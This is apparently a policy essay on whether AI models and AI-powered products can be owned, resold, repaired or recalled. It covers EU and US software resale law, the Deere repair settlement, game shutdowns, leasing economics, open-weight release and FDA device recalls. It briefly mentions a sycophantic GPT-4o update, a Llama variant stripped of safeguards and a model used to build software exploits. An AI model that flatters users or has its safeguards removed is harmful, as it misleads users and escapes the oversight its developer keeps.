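Suppose a hospital in Europe or California pays a developer a one-time fee of two million dollars for a model that reads X-rays. The hospital keeps the weights on its own server under a perpetual licence that forbids transfer and fine-tuning and limits use to its own patients. Three years later, the hospital closes its X-ray department and wants to sell its copy to a clinic.

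In California the licence would probably meet all three parts of the Vernor test. The hospital could not sell its copy without the developer's consent, and the clinic would infringe copyright each time it loaded the weights into memory. Under the UsedSoft test the hospital bought its copy, because it paid the full value for permanent use. It could sell that copy to the clinic with every patch installed, if it disabled any copy it kept. It could not keep using the model for half its doctors and sell the rest of the licence.

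Even the European result gives the hospital less than full ownership. Exhaustion ends the developer's control over resale of that copy, but the developer keeps the right to alter the program. EU law makes an exception for changes that a lawful buyer needs to use the program as intended, including the correction of errors, and under the directive's preamble a contract may not prohibit such corrections. The hospital might rely on this exception to retrain a model that keeps missing a type of fracture, but it would have a much weaker case for teaching the model to read brain scans. Owning an encrypted copy also would not entitle the hospital to the key.

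It is also unclear whether these rules cover weights. The UsedSoft ruling rests on a directive about computer programs, and a weights file is a large table of numbers that a program uses. If a court treated weights as another kind of work, the EU's general copyright directive would apply, and its preamble refers to exhaustion for physical objects. A court might even decide that copyright does not protect numbers produced by automated training. The developer would then have to rely on contract and trade secrecy, and the hospital would need no first-sale defence against a copyright claim. The UsedSoft ruling also concerns copies that customers pay for, so it does not settle the status of weights published free under a licence.

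None of this helps the customer of a hosted model, who has no copy to own or resell.

### Deere: owning the machine without the repair tools

Farmers who own their tractors have still had trouble controlling how they are repaired. Deere, the American manufacturer of John Deere equipment, makes the only software tools that can perform every electronic repair on its machines. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, Deere supplied the full tools only to authorised dealers. Some new electronic parts need "pairing", in which a technician programs the machine to accept them, so a farmer with the right part and the skill to fit it could still need a dealer.

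The FTC and five states pursued a competition case against Deere that began in January 2025. They alleged that Deere had unlawfully monopolised repair services, causing delays and raising costs. Deere called the case baseless and said it could not monopolise repairs because it did not do them itself. The parties announced a settlement on 8 July 2026, in which Deere neither admits nor denies the allegations. The settlement takes effect as a court order only when the judge signs it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

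For ten years Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. These include the means to read and clear fault codes, reprogram and pair parts, and search technical manuals. The same duty covers new tools once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have them. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. Deere will also pay the states $1 million towards their costs. In April it had separately agreed to a $99 million settlement with farmers. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that Deere also promised in that settlement to change its repair practices for ten years.

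Reactions to the FTC settlement were mostly favourable. Lipton (2026) reported in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* that advocates welcomed it but that it raised questions about why the government had not gone to trial. The FTC's chairman, Ferguson (2026), had opposed filing the suit in January 2025 because it interrupted settlement talks that he thought could have brought farmers relief sooner.

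The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), as filed with the court, defines an "owner" as anyone who owns or leases the equipment. A farmer who leases a tractor therefore gets the same access to repair tools as one who bought it, and neither acquires any of Deere's intellectual property. This weakens the link many advocates assume between the right to repair and ownership. A regulator could give someone who leases a household robot its fault logs, a tool for pairing a replacement hand, and the means to reinstall its software, while the company still owned the robot and its weights.

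An unnamed company supplies engines for a limited number of Deere models, and Deere needs that company's approval before offering some repair functions for those engines. The order requires Deere to make its best reasonable efforts to get the approval, but the supplier could still refuse. A toymaker or robot company that builds its product on another developer's AI model would have the same difficulty if a regulator told it to open the product to repair.

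### Stop Killing Games: a product that needs the seller's server

Repair tools don't help when a product depends on a server that its maker has shut down. Many video games now need a connection to the publisher's servers, sometimes only to check that the player has paid. When the publisher closes those servers, the game may stop working. The Stop Killing Games campaign followed Ubisoft's shutdown of *The Crew*, a racing game, in April 2024, according to *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026).

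The organisers petitioned the EU for a law requiring publishers to leave each game playable at the end of its commercial life. They did not ask for ownership of the games' intellectual property or for continuing support from the publisher. They complained that "the customer is left with nothing after 'buying' a game". The European Commission (2026) counted more than 1.29 million signatures.

On 16 June 2026, the Commission declined to propose such a law. In its reply, *On the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) 'Stop Destroying Videogames'* (2026), it called the proposed duty disproportionate. Publishers would face engineering costs and might have to disclose trade secrets, and players could face security risks once nobody maintained the software. Some games also contain music or brands that the publisher has licensed for only a few years.

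The Commission pointed instead to refunds. A customer who pays in advance for five years of a game that closes after four can reclaim the price of the fifth. If the contract sets no end date, the refund depends on how long the customer could reasonably have expected the game to last. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted these provisions, so the amount due in a typical case is uncertain. The Commission plans to discuss a voluntary industry code by the end of 2026.

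Consumer groups had told the Commission that most players want to keep the game rather than get a refund. European Pirates, in *European Commission Rejects Legislative Action on "Stop Destroying Videogames" Initiative* (2026), also argued that people should keep digital products they have bought even after a publisher ends support. Their case is strongest for single-player games that go online only to verify the purchase, since the publisher could remove that check and have no further obligations.

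California has so far required only disclosure. A 2024 state law, AB 2426, requires sellers to tell customers clearly when a digital purchase gives them only a licence. This helps customers decide whether to buy, but it doesn't require sellers to keep the product running. A later bill on the closure of games, AB 1921, failed in a state senate committee, as Holt (2026) reported in *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*.

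A duty to leave the product working would be far more demanding for a robot or toy whose model runs on the developer's servers than for most games. The company would have to provide a smaller model that runs on the device, arrange for another host, or hand over the weights. If the model were one of the most capable, handing over the weights would end the control that O'Brien and colleagues want developers to keep. A refund avoids this conflict, but an elderly owner who relied on the robot would still be without it.

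### Why a supplier may prefer to lease

Suppliers have commercial reasons to avoid selling, even when the product is harmless. The economist Ronald Coase described one in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). A company that sells a durable product competes with its own past sales. Once the keenest customers have bought, the company gains by cutting the price for everyone else, and customers who foresee the cut will not pay the full price at the start. Leasing avoids this problem. Jeremy Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) compared selling and leasing in a two-period model.

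Take a robot that lasts exactly two years, does not wear out, and costs nothing to make. One company supplies it, and money next year is worth as much as money now. In each year, the price at which customers will take Q robots for that year's use is

P = 100 − Q.

If the company rents out Q robots, it earns Q(100 − Q) a year. It earns the most by renting out 50 robots at a price of 50, which brings in 2,500 a year, or 5,000 over two years.

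Suppose instead that it sells q₁ robots in the first year. Those robots are still working in the second year, when the company can sell q₂ more at a price of 100 − q₁ − q₂. It earns most from these later sales by choosing

q₂ = (100 − q₁)/2,

which makes the second-year price (100 − q₁)/2 as well. A first-year buyer gets a year's use, worth 100 − q₁ to the least keen buyer, and then holds a robot worth the second-year price. The company can therefore charge

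p₁ = (100 − q₁) + (100 − q₁)/2 = 1.5(100 − q₁).

Its total revenue over the two years is

1.5q₁(100 − q₁) + (100 − q₁)²/4.

This is highest at q₁ = 40. The company sells 40 robots at 90 in the first year, then 30 more at 30 in the second. It earns 3,600 plus 900, or 4,500, which is 500 less than it would earn from renting.

The company could recover the missing 500 if customers believed it would sell 50 robots and then stop. Each robot would be worth 50 each year, so the company could charge 100 and earn 5,000. But after selling those 50, it could make another 625 by selling 25 more at 25. Customers who expect this will pay only 75 in the first year, so total revenue falls to 4,375.

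| | Renting | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, first year | 50 | 40 |
| Robots in use, second year | 50 | 70 |
| Company's revenue | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Value to customers beyond what they pay | 2,500 | 3,250 |

When the company sells, customers as a group gain 750, which is more than the company loses. Software sellers face the same pressure from resale, since buyers could get a used copy of AutoCAD from Vernor for $600 instead of a new licence for $3,750.

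The example assumes a company without close rivals and a product that is as good in its second year as in its first. Neither assumption fits language models well, because downloadable models compete closely with the best closed ones and newer versions quickly replace old ones. Hosting a model also costs money for every answer, which is a reason to charge for continuing use. The argument applies better to robots and other machines that last for years. A company's safety reasons for leasing may still be sincere, but if it would profit from leasing anyway, it should have to support those reasons with evidence.

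Governments have sometimes overruled this preference. IBM used to lease its tabulating machines and early computers rather than sell them. To settle a US antitrust case in 1956, it accepted a court decree that required it to offer the machines for sale as well, in order to promote competition. A similar decree requiring an AI developer to sell the weights of a powerful model would be harder to reconcile with safety, because buyers could copy the weights, which they could not do with a tabulating machine.

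### What $20,000 buys: the 1X robot

The household robot from 1X costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month by subscription. Leaving aside interest and repairs, the monthly payments exceed the purchase price after just over 40 months. Over five years a subscriber would pay $29,940, so the subscription is cheaper for trying the robot but not for keeping it long term.

The buyer gains security of possession, because they owe no further payments and 1X cannot demand the robot back for non-payment. They can also lend it, leave it to a relative, or sell it. But a subscriber who is disappointed with the robot can return it, while a buyer bears the loss in resale value.

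The buyer gains much less control over the software, since 1X updates purchased robots too. If the robot's software licence meets the Vernor test, an American owner could sell the body but would need permission to pass on the programs that make it move. The librarians foresaw the same problem for used computers. A European owner would be better placed, because the EU directive covers programs built into hardware and a one-off price for permanent use looks like a sale. A second-hand buyer in either place would get no right to any service that runs on the company's servers.

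### Owners who refuse a safety fix

An owner who can refuse bad updates can also refuse good ones. In the earlier example of the robot that gives dangerous advice, an owner who has turned off updates puts visitors and children at risk as well as themselves.

Supporters of ownership can reply that owning something does not exempt a person from safety law. Many countries require car owners to have their vehicles inspected and forbid them to drive a car that fails. The state imposes this duty, so the manufacturer does not need to own the car or be able to switch it off. Legislators could likewise require a robot's owner to install a certified safety patch or stop using the machine.

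The Deere settlement deals with a conflict of this kind. Modern engines limit their own power when the emissions controls fail, and farmers complain that this can strand a machine in the field. The stipulated order requires Deere to supply the means to restore full power in connection with or after a repair. It does not require Deere to break environmental or other laws, and emissions rules still apply to the tractor no matter who holds the tool. A farmer could misuse the tool, but the parties accepted that risk rather than leave every such repair to dealers.

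A duty on owners works only if somebody can find them and check that they comply. This is harder for a robot, which may never leave the house, than for a car, which has a number plate and travels on public roads, so the law would probably need a register of owners that sellers update at each resale. The supplier would also have to issue safety fixes separately from other changes, since an owner might reasonably refuse a patch that also removes a feature or adds a subscription charge.

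Weights on a private server are even harder to inspect than a robot. In the Oracle case, the Court of Justice acknowledged that it may be hard to establish whether a reseller has disabled its copy, and observed that companies selling software on discs had always faced the same problem. A hidden copy of a database program costs the developer a licence fee, but a hidden copy of a model with a dangerous fault leaves that fault in use. An inspector who does not know the copy exists cannot order anyone to patch it.

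## The case for open release

Unlike a sale, which gives a copy of a model to one buyer on agreed terms, publishing the weights gives a copy to anyone who wants one, including people the developer would never have accepted as customers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out the reasons for open release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI issued in November 2026. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own GLM models and so has a stake in the question, but the framework gives more space to the risks than to the benefits.

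### What people can do with published weights

A developer that hosts a model decides who may test it and how thoroughly. Once the weights are public, researchers, regulators and rival firms can check the developer's claims without asking permission. They can also rehearse attacks, including retraining the model, with the tools an attacker would use. A larger group of testers is also more likely to think of a test the developer missed. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update.

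Some research is impossible without the weights. In interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, a researcher records the numbers inside the model as it processes a sentence, alters some of them, and sees how the answer changes. An API normally returns only the answer. Published weights also stay the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, when a hosted model might have been retired. The team usually still cannot repeat the training, because most developers do not release the data.

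A hospital or bank can run a published model on its own machines, so its patients' or customers' records never reach the developer. A small enough model can run on a phone with no signal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis this way. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its report also lists the weak points.

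Published weights also help people whom commercial developers neglect. Few companies could profit from speech software in te reo Māori, the Māori language, but Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that makes its own. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so the example supports local control of AI at least as strongly as it supports open release. A Swiss public consortium released its national model along with the training data and code.

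Finally, open release makes customers less dependent on any one company. If a firm that hosts a published model raises its price, another firm can host the same model for less. DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla, and customers who had built on its published models could look for another host or run their own copies. To avoid a similar increase, customers of a closed model would have had to switch to a different model and retest their products.

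Users of open models still depend on a few developers for new versions. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reported that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Such limits could stop future releases, but they would not remove the copies people already had. These users benefit because nobody can take back a published model.

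The right to run a model does not make running it easy. A company that runs its own copy takes on work that the developer of a hosted model does for all its customers. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named the cost of computing as a difficulty with open models and 24% named maintenance and updates. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

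### What the developer gives up

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found in a 2024 report that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw access or moderate how people use the model. The French developer Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. No central server holds the file, so nobody can stop its distribution by shutting one down. Deleting a file from a site such as Hugging Face does not stop people who have copies from sharing them by other means.

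A fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, and many of them must do more than replace a file. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights for its own product must repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result. If it doesn't, the fault stays in its product. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one popular model can make many products fail in the same way.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. It cannot notice that a user is preparing a fraud, or trace a harmful answer back to the person who asked for it. A company that hosts a model can add hidden marks to text or pictures so that others can recognise them as AI-generated, but someone with their own copy can leave the marks out. The developer can still examine altered versions of the model that people publish, and study abuse of similar hosted models for clues, but neither shows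 what people do in private.

The most widely copied models come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 up to its August report, and 151,448 derivatives, meaning models that other people had made from Qwen. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the number of derivatives had passed 170,000 by 1 December. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives. TNW noted that Hugging Face's figures leave out downloads from other sites, including Alibaba's own, so the true totals may be higher. Google's models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million, as of mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face figures showing 82,506 derivatives of Google's models.

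Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, since one company's computers may fetch the same file thousands of times and one copy may serve millions of people. The totals also provide little information about the most capable models. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads of Z.AI's large GLM-5.3 within a month of its release on 4 September 2026.

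Authorities have some control over large published models. NTIA observed that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where a legal demand can reach the company that owns the machines. A small model on a laptop is much harder to find, but it can usually do less damage. Attackers are harder to stop if they own a large server or are in a country whose data centres ignore legal demands.

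### What an open-weight licence can revoke

A permissive licence lets anyone use, change and pass on a work for any purpose, usually as long as they keep the copyright notices. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 3.2. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that Meta's restrictions on users and uses disqualify Llama 3.2 from being called open source.

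| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.2 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anyone | Anyone, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release need separate permission |
| Prohibited uses | None | A list that Meta sets |
| When permission ends | Copyright permission is irrevocable; patent permission ends if the user sues over patents in the work | Meta may end it after any breach |
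| What the user must then do | No duty to delete | Delete the model and stop using it |

By releasing gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, OpenAI gave up both the legal and the technical power to revoke it. If OpenAI learned that a company was using the model to write fraudulent letters, it would have no right under the licence to make the company delete it. The police could still act against the fraud, regardless of the licence. TNW also reported that Alibaba, which has released more than 460 models under permissive licences, wants to charge the heaviest users. It can write that condition into the licences of new models, but it cannot add a charge to old ones for which it has granted irrevocable permission.

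Meta kept the right to revoke, but it must first learn of a breach. Some breaches are public, and Nobel and colleagues give the example of BadLlama, a version of Llama without its safeguards, which plausibly violated Meta's terms. When someone uploads a version like this, Meta can ask the hosting site to remove it. A company with more than 700 million monthly users is also easy to identify, and its money and lawyers give it good reason to comply. A former employee might report a less visible breach, or an unrelated lawsuit might reveal it. Software can sometimes identify which published model a product came from, although a determined user can disguise the origin.

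A licence breach on a private machine may leave no trace outside that machine. Suppose a small marketing firm uses Llama 3.2 for a prohibited purpose and Meta finds out. Meta can end the licence and write to the firm, which replies that it has deleted the file. Meta would need a court order to check, and even an honest inspection could miss a copy on a backup disk. Most breaches would not justify the expense. Breaches serious enough to justify it, such as an attack by a criminal group, are likely to involve people who never intended to obey the licence.

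Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use do not reliably stay attached when people alter a model and upload the result. Someone who downloads the fourth successive version may never see the original terms. Whether Meta could still bring a claim against that person may depend on whether copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled.

### The comparison with open-source software

Advocates often compare open weights with Linux, the operating system that anyone may inspect and improve and that now runs most web servers. Programmers have a saying that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the Linux comparison in 2024 and argued that open models could be safer than closed ones because more people can inspect them.

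In open-source software, someone who notices a fault can read the code, write a fix and send it to the project's maintainers. The maintainers read and test the fix, then either accept it or explain what is wrong. If they accept it, everyone who installs the next version gets it. If they refuse, the programmer can copy the whole project and continue it separately, which is called a fork.

Testing carries over well to open weights. Thousands of people can look for harmful answers or ways past a safeguard, and publish what they find for other developers to learn from. The freedom to run a copy and build products on it also carries over, as does competition among companies that host or adapt the same model.

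The open-source software model of repair works less well for AI models. A tester can show that a model gives dangerous advice about cleaning products, but cannot identify a single number in the weights file as the cause, because the behaviour depends on a great many numbers at once. Interpretability researchers can sometimes find a pattern linked to a behaviour, but they are far from being able to read the weights as a programmer reads code. Fine-tuning can change the advice, but nobody can read the new weights to see what else changed. The developer therefore cannot review an outsider's repair line by line and has to test the whole model again before adopting it.

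Nobel and colleagues trace much of the problem to missing training data. Without it, outsiders can adjust a model but cannot rebuild it with a different design or remove the data that caused a fault. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the full account of its training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. The Swiss model shows that a developer can publish everything. Even then, an outsider would need a great deal of computing power to correct the data and retrain the model, whereas anyone with a laptop can correct a line of Linux.

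People have built on published models despite the lack of data. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models released in the first seven months of 2026 with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese models. This shows that many companies find a model useful even when they cannot rebuild it. But the adaptations include compressed copies and versions for particular chips, so they are not evidence that outsiders can develop an independent successor.

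Open-source software also has better ways of delivering repairs. A browser such as Firefox normally updates itself, and Linux suppliers send fixes to their users. A weights file has no such channel unless the person who runs it builds one. Even with a good channel, an attacker can read a published fix and work out the flaw before users get the update. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks, described in a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, needed only one click from the victim.

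### Marginal risk and the advice of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
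4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, criminals already write scam emails by hand, and email companies already block many of them by checking the sender and the links. Showing that a model can write a convincing scam is only the first step in assessing the risk. The added risk is the extra money victims lose because more scams get through and deceive people, and better filters might reduce that loss.

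Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps, so the evidence was too limited to establish how much risk open models added. When they applied the method themselves, they considered the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They considered the added risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent to be substantial and hard to defend against.

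NTIA adopted a similar approach in July 2024. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights posed more of it than closed models, advanced general models posed more of it than smaller models or technologies such as search engines, and future releases posed more of it than models already public. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. It advised the US government instead to collect and assess evidence and to keep the ability to act if the risks grew.

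The advice was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but NTIA itself pointed out a weakness in it. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may find proof that a release was dangerous only after it has happened. The government could then order the withdrawal of a hosted model, as it did with Claude Fable 5, but if the model had been published, it could only restrict the next release.

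The method can also miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that adds one unit of risk to what is already available. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but the total has risen by ten units. According to Tse and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect but also accept that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk. NTIA cautioned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to release one more.

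The judgment about software flaws has held up worst of those made in 2024. Z.AI was careful with GLM-5.3. It let selected security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox followed within two months. The experiment shows that a 2024 assessment cannot support a release in 2026, even if the six steps still make sense. It does not establish that the release did more harm than good, because defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to find and repair flaws.

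### How far open models trail closed ones

Steps two and four depend on what attackers could get elsewhere, so the gap between open and closed models matters. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model with the same score or better on an index that combines many tests first became publicly available. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day each day since because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

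The gap is short, but it has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, the month of the NTIA report, while DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Other tests show longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity. Barry's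 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Models a few months behind the leading ones can do much more now than in 2024. Ergo now matches Claude Fable 5's June score, although the index covers general ability and does not show that Ergo is equally good at attacking software. Anthropic released Fable 5 only with classifiers around it and could withdraw it within hours, but Amazon has no such power over Ergo.

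A short gap between closed and open models makes open release more useful, because people who want privacy or independence give up less ability to get them. The gap's effect on marginal risk depends on who can already use the closed model. If anyone can, an open model of equal ability mainly frees an attacker from filters, records and the chance of losing their account. If the developer has restricted an ability to trusted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the first open model to match it makes that ability available to everyone. In that case, the gap is the time defenders have to prepare, currently about half a year for cybersecurity.

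Later releases at the same capability level add less risk, since an attacker could use the first one instead. A developer that plans to publish should therefore repeat the comparison just before release and include every model already public. The developer of the first open model at a new level has the hardest case to make, because it cannot point to another open model that already carries the same risk.

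## Whether corrections reach products in use: medical devices

Nobody can measure how often users of downloaded models install a fix, because nobody knows who has copies. The record is better for medical devices. Hospitals and patients own many of the devices they use, a growing number of devices contain AI, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had recall rules since the 1970s.

### From first report to closure

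A recall usually begins when complaints or the manufacturer's own tests reveal a fault. The manufacturer then chooses between a correction and a removal, which FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines. A correction deals with the device where it is, for example by repairing, modifying or relabelling it, as when a ventilator gets new software on the ward. A removal takes the device elsewhere for the same purposes, as when a ventilator goes back to the factory for a new motor. Either counts as a recall if the FDA considers that the product breaks the law seriously enough to justify legal action.

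A manufacturer that acts to reduce a risk to health must report the action to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. *Reports of corrections and removals*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, requires the report to include the fault, any injuries, the number of devices affected, and the name and address of every customer who received them. The manufacturer does not need the FDA's approval before it starts repairs. Routine servicing and changes that only improve performance do not need to be reported.

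The FDA assesses the hazard and puts the recall in one of three classes:

- Class I: use of the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

The manufacturer writes to its direct customers, explains what to do with the device, and where appropriate asks them to notify anyone they supplied. It then conducts effectiveness checks by contacting customers again to verify that they received the notice and acted on it. Level A checks cover all customers, Level C covers 10%, and Level D covers 2%, while Level E requires no checks. The manufacturer usually reports to the FDA every two to four weeks on how many customers have responded and how many products it has corrected or taken back.

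The FDA closes a recall when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the products have been dealt with. A closed recall can therefore leave some faulty devices in use.

Manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves, but the FDA can compel one. Lexaris' copy of the regulation, *21 CFR Part 810*, sets out the steps. If the FDA finds it more likely than not that a device would cause serious harm or death, it may order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The manufacturer may ask for a hearing or a written review. The FDA can then extend the order to require a recall. In its 2024 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the FDA expected to issue no more than two orders a year under these powers. The powers probably still encourage manufacturers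 to act first.

### A duty that does not depend on ownership

A manufacturer has the same duties whether a hospital bought a scanner or leases it. Under the general recall rules, a recall should reach "consignees", which eCFR defines as anyone who received, purchased or used the product. The manufacturer does not need to own the device or control it remotely to correct it, because it can send instructions, parts or a technician.

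Under Part 810, however, the FDA may not order the recall of a device from individuals, although the manufacturer must make sure they receive a warning. The FDA also may not order a device removed from a hospital if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it there, unless the hospital can immediately get an equivalent replacement.

Tracing the devices depends on records that begin with the sale. The FDA advises manufacturers to mark products with codes that identify each batch, and to keep distribution records for longer than the products' expected life. Because a record of the first sale does not show where a device went next, the FDA can order manufacturers of some products to set up a tracking system. According to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from a professional body for regulatory staff, these products include implants meant to stay in the body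 for more than a year and life-sustaining equipment used outside hospitals and clinics.

### What studies of AI device recalls found

Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to run new trials on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of 950 AI-enabled devices to its recall database in November 2024. It found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. The study counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a fault shared by several products could count several times.

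| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This percentage is the share of recalls that came early, not the share of devices recalled. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Many of the devices were also new, and any recall of a device cleared in 2024 had to fall within its first year because the study ended that November.

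The study provides less evidence on whether corrections reached devices in use. The FDA had not closed 108 of the recalls by the end of the study, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A recall may remain open because thousands of units are still faulty or because a few customers never replied, and Lee and colleagues do not report what share of units the manufacturers had corrected. They also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, but an observational study cannot establish that better testing would have prevented the recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

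Two other studies give different counts. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. Software design caused 42% of them, compared with 7% for 510(k) devices in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of those that were software alone. Some recalls of "AI devices" therefore probably involve faults in parts of the machine other than the AI.

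Ren and colleagues also looked at the problems that users, manufacturers and European regulators had reported for each device. The most common problem among the 43 recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, was that they were used in ways the manufacturer hadn't expected. A patch may not solve that, since the hospital may also need to retrain staff or stop using the device for certain patients.

Manufacturers change software far more often than they recall it. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Some of those versions may have corrected faults that no recall study counted. Other faults never produce an event to report. For example, an AI that reads scans might gradually lose accuracy when a hospital's equipment or patients change. *AEGIS*, another 2026 paper, points out that the FDA's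 adverse event database cannot capture this kind of gradual loss.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a serious obstacle for AI products, whose makers may want to retrain them often. A predetermined change control plan reduces the delay. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original device, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer may later make the listed changes without another submission. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on safety.

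FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes several hypothetical cases. In one, software in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing appreciably more emergencies.

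The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it by the method in the plan. False alarms fall by a third, a statistically significant drop. The new version detects 89.5% of emergencies, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in detection rate runs from −2 to +1 points. Because the whole interval lies above −3, the manufacturer may release the new version once it has updated the labelling and told users. If a smaller test had given the same 89.5% but an interval from −4 to +3, the new version would have failed, because the interval would have included losses of more than 3 points.

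If retraining unexpectedly enables the model to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission even if the model is better in every respect. The plan covered only the detection of instability that had already started, and it contained no method for testing predictions. A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the agreed test. In another FDA case, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but loses the exemption because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard.

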